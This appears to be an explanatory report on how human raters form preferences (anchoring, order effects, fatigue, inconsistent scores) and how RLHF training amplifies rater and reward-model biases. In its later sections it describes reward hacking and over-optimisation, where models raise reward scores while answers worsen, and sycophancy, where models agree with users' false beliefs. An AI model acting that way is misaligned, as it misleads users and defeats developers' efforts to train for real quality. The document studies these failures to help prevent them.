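Respondents to the Alaska survey voted once or twice on a programme most of them had never considered, whereas each of Whitfill and Slocum's raters made thousands of judgments. Practice can teach people how a task works and make their answers more consistent. It is less likely to teach raters to notice a false citation, because they rarely find out whether they chose well. Over a long run of judgments, early answers can also influence later ones, and people may get tired. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with prices, and researchers have barely measured these effects in comparisons of AI outputs.

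### What practice can teach

Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, tested three accounts of what happens when someone answers a question about value:

- People already know what they want, so one yes-or-no question reveals it.
- People have to find out what they want through repetition and experience. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis.
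- People start from an arbitrary number and then keep their later answers consistent with it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, proposed this account.

Like the Alaska survey, the test asked a yes-or-no question at one price and then a second question at a higher or lower price. The first price tends to anchor answers to the second question. Bateman and colleagues found that this anchoring faded as people repeated the process, and that their preferences came closer to what standard economic theory predicts. They concluded that the discovered preference hypothesis fitted best.

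This is encouraging for AI ratings, because contingent valuation respondents don't receive the good after each answer, so they can't learn from results. They may instead have got used to the format or worked out what they thought. A rater might similarly need fifty pairs to decide how much a friendly tone makes up for a missing step. But a rater can also settle on a bad habit, such as rewarding confident wording, and apply it very consistently.

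*Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)* studies what people in Chile would pay for renewable energy. It adds a fourth possibility, that answers are both arbitrary and inconsistent. The table applies all four possibilities to raters, and its last two columns are inferences.

| Kind of preference | What a rater's answers would look like | What more practice would do |
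|---|---|---|
| Well formed from the start | Steady from the first pair | Very little |
| Discovered through experience | Erratic at first, then steady, whatever the rater saw first | Improve the answers |
| Consistent but arbitrary | Steady, but dependent on what the rater saw first | Reinforce an accident |
| Inconsistent and arbitrary | Erratic throughout | Nothing |

A developer can't tell whether experienced raters' preferences are discovered or arbitrary just by checking whether the raters are consistent. To find out, the developer would have to start different raters on different examples and see whether their judgments later converged.

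### Traders learn from their losses

Some of the best-known evidence for learning concerns the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with something once they own it. This effect is one explanation for the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Researchers can test for it by giving each person one of two similar goods at random and offering to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should swap, because about half would have received the good they liked less.

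The economist John List studied traders in real markets and found that market experience greatly reduced the endowment effect. Only people with a lot of trading experience overcame it. List did not assign that experience at random, so people who part with things easily may be more likely to become frequent traders. It is also unclear how trading teaches people to overcome the effect.

One plausible explanation is that traders can see when refusing a good offer loses them money, for example when a baseball card they kept falls in price. A rater, however, usually chooses before anyone knows whether the advice works, and a test item shows only whether the rater's choice matched the employer's.

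The endowment effect needs something to own, and a rater who sees two new answers side by side owns neither. But one answer might feel like the existing one if the rater wrote it, or if an app shows it first and then offers a replacement. Suppose that the replacement is clearer by one unit but less detailed by 0.7 units, and that people count a loss twice as heavily as a gain:

| Which answer feels like the existing one | Value of the replacement minus value of the original | Share choosing the replacement |
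|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 57% |
| The original | 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 | 40% |
| The replacement | 2 × 1 − 0.7 = 1.3 | 79% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same two answers could get opposite verdicts even with no money involved. Hiding which answer came first should remove most of the effect. Practice probably wouldn't remove it, because a rater who keeps favoring the original never sees what is lost by doing so.

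The gap could also return if a developer asked for dollar amounts. Whitfill and Slocum asked what raters would pay for the better answer. If they had asked how much raters would need to be paid to accept the worse one, the amounts would probably have been higher.

### A consistent pattern from an arbitrary start

Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one item. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Although the students were unsure what a cordless keyboard or a cordless trackball was worth, more than 95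 percent of them valued the keyboard more.

Experience did not remove the effect in a second experiment, where 132 students named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone first heard a 30-second sample. Some then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They all then set prices for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. A random price decided whether they heard the noise and were paid. Ariely and colleagues found that students first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap did not narrow significantly over the nine rounds.

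These students did experience the results of their choices, so results alone may not be enough for learning. The group that started with 50 cents asked for higher prices and earned $1.53 on average, while the other group earned $2.16, but the first group had no sign that it was turning down money others were happy to accept. Raters are in a similar position if they see what an AI system does after training but can't tell which of their judgments made it worse.

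The first anchor also had more influence than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after considering payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three amounts, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who started with 90 cents asked for 63.

Seeing other people's answers made the anchor's influence harder to detect. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, with all bids posted on a board. Bids within each group became more alike, but the high-anchor groups did not converge with the low-anchor groups. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. Similarly, raters who discuss difficult cases with their team could come to agree with one another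 while their ratings drift away from those of a team at another vendor.

### Can a choice between two answers be arbitrary too?

The stable ranking of keyboards and trackballs suggests that pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem. In another experiment with noises, 90 students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had changed the prices they asked but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise.

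Those comparisons were fairly easy, though, and AI answers often differ in ways that people aren't sure they like. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which people sometimes had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying it. A rater might be equally unsure whether a safety warning at the end of a recipe is helpful or annoying.

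Suppose one rater first sees a silly warning and decides that warnings are worth −0.5 units, while another first sees a sensible one and decides that they are worth 0.5. If two recipes are identical except that one has a warning, the first rater will choose the recipe with the warning 38 percent of the time and the second rater will choose it 62 percent of the time. Both may keep using these values for thousands of pairs.

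If a thousand raters start with different examples, the effects of those first examples should roughly cancel out. They won't cancel with only five raters, or if the training guide shows everyone the same silly warning first. Using the same examples for everyone makes raters more consistent with one another, but it also gives them the same starting point. This is an inference from the experiments with prices and needs testing on AI outputs.

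### How earlier questions affect later answers

Anchoring is one of several ways in which earlier questions can affect later answers. The experiment with 90 students also varied the order of the noises. Some students priced the shortest noise first and others the longest:

| Length of noise | Average price when the noises got longer | Average price when the noises got shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
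| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups priced the 300-second noise after one other noise, but students who had just priced a shorter one asked for about 50 percent more than those who had just priced a longer one. Students were also more sensitive to length when they could compare noises. Those who started with the longest noise asked for only 37 percent more for it than the other group asked for the shortest, although it lasted six times as long. Within each group, students asked for at least 89 percent more for the longest noise than for the shortest.

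Choice experiments show order effects too. In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) asked a large sample of people to choose repeatedly among improvements to tap water. They tested whether choices depended on a question's position in the sequence or on the options that came before it, and found robust evidence of order effects. Showing people all the choices in advance changed the pattern of the effects but did not remove them.

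*A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions* examined a similar problem in a survey about putting overhead power lines underground. Preferences in the first of several choices did not differ significantly from those in a survey with only one choice. In later choices, the costs people had already seen influenced their answers. The paper offers three possible explanations, which apply to AI ratings to different degrees:

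- People may reject a project strategically because an earlier one was a better deal. This matters little to a rater who faces no costs.
- An earlier cost may become a reference point that makes the next one seem high or low. An excellent answer could similarly make the next one seem poor.
- People may treat cost as a clue to how good a project is. Raters could also learn from earlier answers, for example by discovering that good travel advice mentions visas.

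A change in reference point should do more harm when raters judge answers one at a time than when they compare pairs. If an excellent answer raises a rater's standard by one unit, a borderline answer's chance of a thumbs up falls from 50 to 27 percent. In a pairwise comparison, the higher standard applies to both answers and cancels out. But a rater who has just learned to look for visa rules may give them more weight in the next pair, which could change which answer wins.

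That change might be an improvement, so a rater's first judgments aren't necessarily the best ones. The power-line survey could use answers to a single yes-or-no question as a benchmark because, according to economic theory, people have a reason to answer such a question truthfully. A rater's first comparison of two AI answers lacks that theoretical support, and the rater may still be working out the instructions.

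Shuffling items keeps one topic from always following another. This spreads order effects across the dataset but doesn't remove them from individual judgments. The experiment on labelling hate speech and offensive language changed the order of two questions about the same texts, so it did not test whether judging one pair of AI answers affects how raters judge the next.

### Tiredness and strain

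The evidence on fatigue in choice experiments is mixed. People can become more accurate as they answer more questions, probably because they get used to the task. Learning and fatigue may also cancel out, so stable accuracy doesn't prove that nobody is tired. Most of these surveys are far shorter than a rater's working day, so results from a dozen choices about tap water may not hold for a rater comparing the thousandth pair of chatbot answers.

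Tired raters, like careless ones, do more harm if they share a shortcut than if they choose at random. Suppose answer A is shorter than answer B but better by one unit, so alert raters choose A 73 percent of the time. If a third of all judgments come from tired raters who choose at random, A still gets 65 percent of the votes. If the tired raters always pick the longer answer instead, A gets only 49 percent and narrowly loses.

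Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work may also change what raters like. They write the chance of choosing y over y′ in reply to prompt x as:

P(y over y′, in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′ | x, s) − r(y | x, s)))

Here r is the value the rater gives an answer, and s is the rater's state, such as rested or strained. The reward model learns from a mixture of judgments made in different states. Suppose rested raters prefer a measured reply to an instantly soothing one by one unit, and strained raters prefer the soothing reply by the same amount. If 40 percent of judgments come from strained raters, the measured reply is chosen about 55 percent of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.19 instead of the rested raters' gap of 1. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't correct this.

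The hypothesis still needs testing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters changing their minds. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from comparisons of ordinary AI answers. Strain could carry over to these comparisons if the same people move between the two kinds of work.

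Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing this idea. Many record when a rater made each judgment, but usually not how long the rater had been working, when they took breaks or what they had seen before. A developer could collect that information and repeat a few pairs of answers in each shift without telling the raters. Raters who change their minds in both directions may just be inconsistent, but if they increasingly favour longer or more soothing answers late in the shift, fatigue or strain is a more likely cause, especially if a break reverses the change.

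### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent people are by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar material. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. They counted two scores as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
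|---|---|---|
| What people scored | AI replies | Requests to an AI |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with inconsistent scores | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median rate among individual raters | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages differ so much because the first counts every pair equally and the second counts every rater equally. Both can be correct only if some raters contributed many pairs and were much more consistent than the rest. The 19.9 percent figure may therefore overstate how consistent the typical rater was, although a rate based on only one or two pairs per person is not very reliable.

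Some PRISM participants gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One scored a standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and classed 25 of them (57 percent) as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real opinion behind them, and another 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot.

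All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57 percent figure doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes or measure how often people score identical replies consistently. The classification also depended partly on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues treated an inconsistent score as a non-attitude when the reply, such as a greeting, gave people little reason to have a preference, so all the inconsistencies on generic content unsurprisingly fell into that category.

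PluriHarms compared scores for three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording. With only three pairs, the average could depend heavily on the particular wording.

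People were better at putting requests in order. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, and people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in only 7.9 percent of 392 comparisons. As with the keyboard and the trackball, people's relative judgments seem steadier than their numbers, though the two results come from different requests and use different cutoffs.

These findings therefore can't show how often raters would reverse a pairwise comparison. Someone in a generous mood might add 40 points to every reply without changing which one they prefer. A reversal also wouldn't prove that the rater had no preference. A rater who chooses answer A 73 percent of the time will give the same verdict on two occasions only 61 percent of the time, if each choice is independent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a preference can be real but weak.

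Inconsistency may also push ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average than those of the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random noise around a common average would not produce this pattern. The scale may explain part of it, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. No one has tested whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

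### Would higher stakes help?

Low stakes are a separate problem from repetition. People can answer even a single question carelessly if it is trivial, and repetition need not make them careless when the judgments are important. Paying more for good work should reduce errors caused by lack of effort, such as random choices that shrink the score differences a reward model learns.

Effort is less useful against an influence that people don't notice. The students who offered $16 or $56 for the keyboard knew that they might have to pay. In the experiment with 90 students, Ariely and colleagues made the noises and the payments ten times as large as before. Students with social security numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, 62 percent more than the $3.55 that the rest asked for. With smaller payments, the difference had been about 50 percent. The higher stakes clearly did not remove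 the anchoring, but the anchors also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that stakes have no effect.

Bonuses for correct judgments did not stop Wen and colleagues' participants from accepting wrong programs either. A bonus can motivate someone to write another test, but it doesn't help them work out which test would expose the mistake.

Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it can't explain all of it, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. People can pay attention and still have no opinion about a greeting. If a developer paid them a bonus for scoring it the same way each time, they could earn the bonus by remembering their last score.

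## Which errors matter once a model is trained on the ratings?

A valuation survey produces an average or a total, and errors in survey responses carry over into it at roughly their original size. Developers use ratings to train a reward model, then train an AI system to score as highly as possible on it. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect on this second stage of training. But if an error favours something the system can easily change, such as the length of its answers, training can amplify it until it outweighs the improvements raters wanted. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't remove errors of this kind.

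### An average and a target

The Alaska economists estimated that the average household would pay at least $53.60 to prevent another spill. Multiplying that by the number of households gives a total for a damage claim. If people overstated their values by 10 percent, the total is 10 percent too high. The error doesn't grow beyond that, because the programme people were asked to value stays as the interviewers described it.

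Suppose instead that an agency wrote 10,000 versions of the programme and adopted the one with the highest stated value. It would probably choose the version that mentioned the best-loved animals, whether or not that version protected the Sound better. RLHF is more like this search, because training keeps adjusting the AI system's answers to raise their scores.

### Errors that cancel

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give a formula for the best possible model when developers maximise reward but penalise movement away from the model's earlier behaviour. For each answer to a prompt:

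new probability = old probability × exp(λ × score) / Z

Here λ is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty. Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies both the numerator of the formula and Z by exp(5λ), so the probabilities don't change. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't change either, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. If raters overvalued every answer to prompts about charity by 5 units but didn't overvalue answers to prompts about spreadsheets, the best model would be the same.

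The same kind of error matters in a survey. In the earlier shopping example, a greater inclination to buy raised stated willingness to pay from $6 to $8, which would make a survey total a third too high.

Doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as doubling λ, so the developer can undo it by doubling the penalty. This doesn't work if the gaps are exaggerated more on some topics than on others.

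### How a small bonus for length grows

An invented example shows how training can amplify an error. Suppose an AI system's answers average 600 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200 words. Content quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2 units and is unrelated to length. Raters judge the content but also give an answer 0.1 units of credit for every extra 100 words. This bias is hard to notice because, when two answers have equally good content, the one that is 100 words longer wins only 52.5 percent of comparisons.

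A reward model that learns these judgments perfectly will use this formula:

score = content + 0.1 × extra length in hundreds of words

If content and length both follow a bell curve, training shifts the average of each by λ times its weight in the score times its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

- Content improves by λ × 1 × 0.2², or 0.04λ units.
- Length grows by λ × 0.1 × 2², or 0.4λ hundreds of words, which is 40λ words.

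Now suppose 600 words is the right length for users, and an answer's value falls with the square of its distance from that length. An answer that is 400 words too long loses 0.2 units of value, and one 800 words too long loses 0.8.

| Strength of optimisation, λ | Average length | Gain in reward score | Gain in content | Cost of added length | Net benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
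| 5 | 800 words | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1,000 words | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1,400 words | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30 | 1,800 words | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.80 | −0.60 |

The reward score rises throughout, but users benefit most when λ is 10. When λ is 20 they are no better off than before training, and at 30 they are worse off. The raters' bias is 0.1 units per 100 words in every row.

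The bias does more damage when the answers are more alike in content. If the standard deviation of content were 0.1 instead of 0.2, training would improve content only a quarter as much but lengthen answers just as much. At a λ of 10, users would then lose 0.1 units instead of gaining 0.2.

### Features that come along with quality

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When optimisation is weak, the average level of any feature changes by about λ times its covariance with the reward, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. A feature can therefore spread even if raters don't like it, as long as it tends to appear in answers they like for other reasons.

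Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this with a model they had trained to use an irrelevant keyword more often in its better answers. When two answers were otherwise similar, the AI judge that supplied the preferences usually preferred the one without the keyword. Yet even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, using a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the share containing it from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. The share did not rise when the keyword was unrelated to quality. Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

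OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less artificial case. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for that style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI suggests that reusing the models' outputs as training examples can reinforce such habits.

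OpenAI designed that reward to encourage a playful style, so the case shows that a small quirk in a reward can spread, but it isn't evidence that raters cause such quirks. Goblins are also easy to spot. If raters slightly favour confident wording because they can't check the facts, the change in a model's tone could be much harder to notice.

### Reward models can add errors of their own

The length example assumed that the reward model copied raters' judgments perfectly. Real reward models can rely on surface features more than people do, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

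To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of that feature, such as by making the answer longer, while changing as little else as possible. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better.

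On average, reward models were more likely to choose versions with the features (a correlation of +0.36), while people were slightly less likely to (−0.12). The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They chose lists about as often as people did.

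Some of this may come from the reward models' training data, where raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, and a reward model could learn to reward the jargon itself. The preference for length is harder to explain this way, because length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs.

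The results depend partly on how the researchers made the pairs. Their longer answers contained padding, so people's dislike of them doesn't show that people dislike useful detail. The researchers also judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because many of the questions needed specialist knowledge.

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the answer that raters had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5 percent of pairs after this training, down from 39.4 percent, and the gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

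Most of the improvement in agreement came from jargon, where disagreement fell by 17 points, and vagueness, where it fell by 23. The changes for length, lists and sycophancy were small enough to be due to chance, and disagreement rose slightly for the last two. The remedy also works only for features a developer already suspects. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train an AI system with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear how much the correction would improve a system's answers.

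### When the score rises but quality falls

Over-optimisation happens when training raises the reward score but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers to score well on a smaller model and checked how the gold model scored them.

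The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the AI system has moved from its starting behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes them.

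Gao and colleagues explain that if a reward model's errors were independent of quality and well behaved, optimising the score would increase quality and error in proportion to their variances. In the length example, content and the length bonus each have a variance of 0.04, so half of every gain in the score comes from length. Such errors would slow improvement in quality but not reverse it. They attribute most of the later fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn to score longer answers higher from data where longer answers were better, and then do the same for answers that are far too long.

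The experiment can't show what happens when people's own judgments are wrong, because it treated the gold model's judgments as correct by definition. If all raters favour length, a gold score based on their ratings would also rise as answers got longer. Answers could therefore start getting worse for users before that score fell.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation still occurs in standard RLHF, in DPO and when developers pick the highest-scoring of several outputs, and that it affects models of different sizes. Correcting for length does not always solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, and may have made it worse.

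In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on the combined judgments of several AI evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training, while the evaluators' scores kept rising. The decline is easy to verify because the tasks were maths problems with known answers.

### More ratings reduce noise but not bias

Suppose raters compare two answers with equally good content, one of which is 200 words longer. They would split evenly if length didn't influence them, but it leads them to choose the longer answer 55 percent of the time. With 100 ratings, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the developer can't tell whether raters have a preference. With 10,000 ratings, the margin is about 1 point, so the developer can be confident that raters prefer the longer answer, but the 5-point bias toward length remains.

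Noise can still do harm in a small dataset. If a few careless raters happen to choose answers that begin with a question, the reward model may learn to score such answers higher, and training can then push the model being trained to produce more of them. More ratings help because careless choices are unlikely to keep favouring the same feature.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much more data helps. They used a large reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and used these to select answers. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

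√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is a limit on how far the AI system may move from its earlier behaviour, measured by KL divergence. If this rule held exactly and K were not the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the improvement by only about 40 percent. The rule also implies that developers should raise K only as fast as log M, since raising it faster risks over-optimising.

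Aouad and colleagues then added random noise that changed 33.6 percent of the labels, with mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality. The same rule still fitted well, though slightly less closely. This is good evidence that training can tolerate a lot of random error. But the noise did not consistently favour any feature of the answers, so the result doesn't apply to a bias that raters share. Aouad and colleagues also leave testing with human preferences to future work.

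Shapira and colleagues examine the opposite case, in which unlimited data removes sampling noise. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user's false belief, the reward model will learn to favour them too, and more ratings won't help.

They also tested public reward models on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. On about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so optimisation amplifies the reward models' good judgments as well as their bad ones.

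### Stopping early, combining reward models and adding checks

Developers can reply that they limit how far they optimise and use more than one reward model. In the length example, stopping at a λ of 10 avoids the worst outcome, but users still gain only 0.2 units, half of what the better content is worth. If raters keep giving the same credit for length, they will report that the answers are still improving at a λ of 30, when users are worse off than at the start. To know when to stop, the developer needs evidence that doesn't share the raters' bias, such as whether users finish reading the answers or solve their problem.

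Penalising a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour may not be much better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Using several reward models helps with errors that differ between them. Suppose ten reward models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. Averaging their scores reduces that to about 0.09. But if all ten learned the length bonus from the same ratings, their average contains the full bonus. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models had differed since early in training, but did not eliminate it, because the models still made similar mistakes.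 *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about shared mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between reward models gives no information about an error they all share.

Checkable rewards, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs, can add information that raters lack. Suppose a reliable check doubles the weight on content in the length example. Training then needs a λ of only 5 to improve content by 0.4 units, and it adds 200 words instead of 400. The net benefit to users rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The length bonus remains, though, so answers would again become too long if the developer optimised much harder.

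The balance between rewards also matters. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. At the time, the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Many qualities, including tone and whether advice is worth its length, have no reliable automatic check. Developers can subtract a bias they know about from the reward. In the example, removing 0.1 units for every extra 100 words would leave users with the full 0.4 units of better content at a λ of 10. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and training could exploit the detector's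 mistakes.

Corrections are harder when an unwanted feature really does accompany quality. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist over-optimisation, and also collected new preferences repeatedly. Where these methods slowed the spread of the keyword during training, the answers also improved less.

A developer can look for a bias before training by exaggerating the feature suspected of causing it. Detecting the length bonus in answers that differ by 100 words would take well over a thousand ratings, because the longer answer wins only 52.5 percent of the time. If the developer pads one answer with 800 extra words and the bonus stays the same per word, the padded answer should win about 69 percent of the time, and 100 ratings would usually be enough to detect that.
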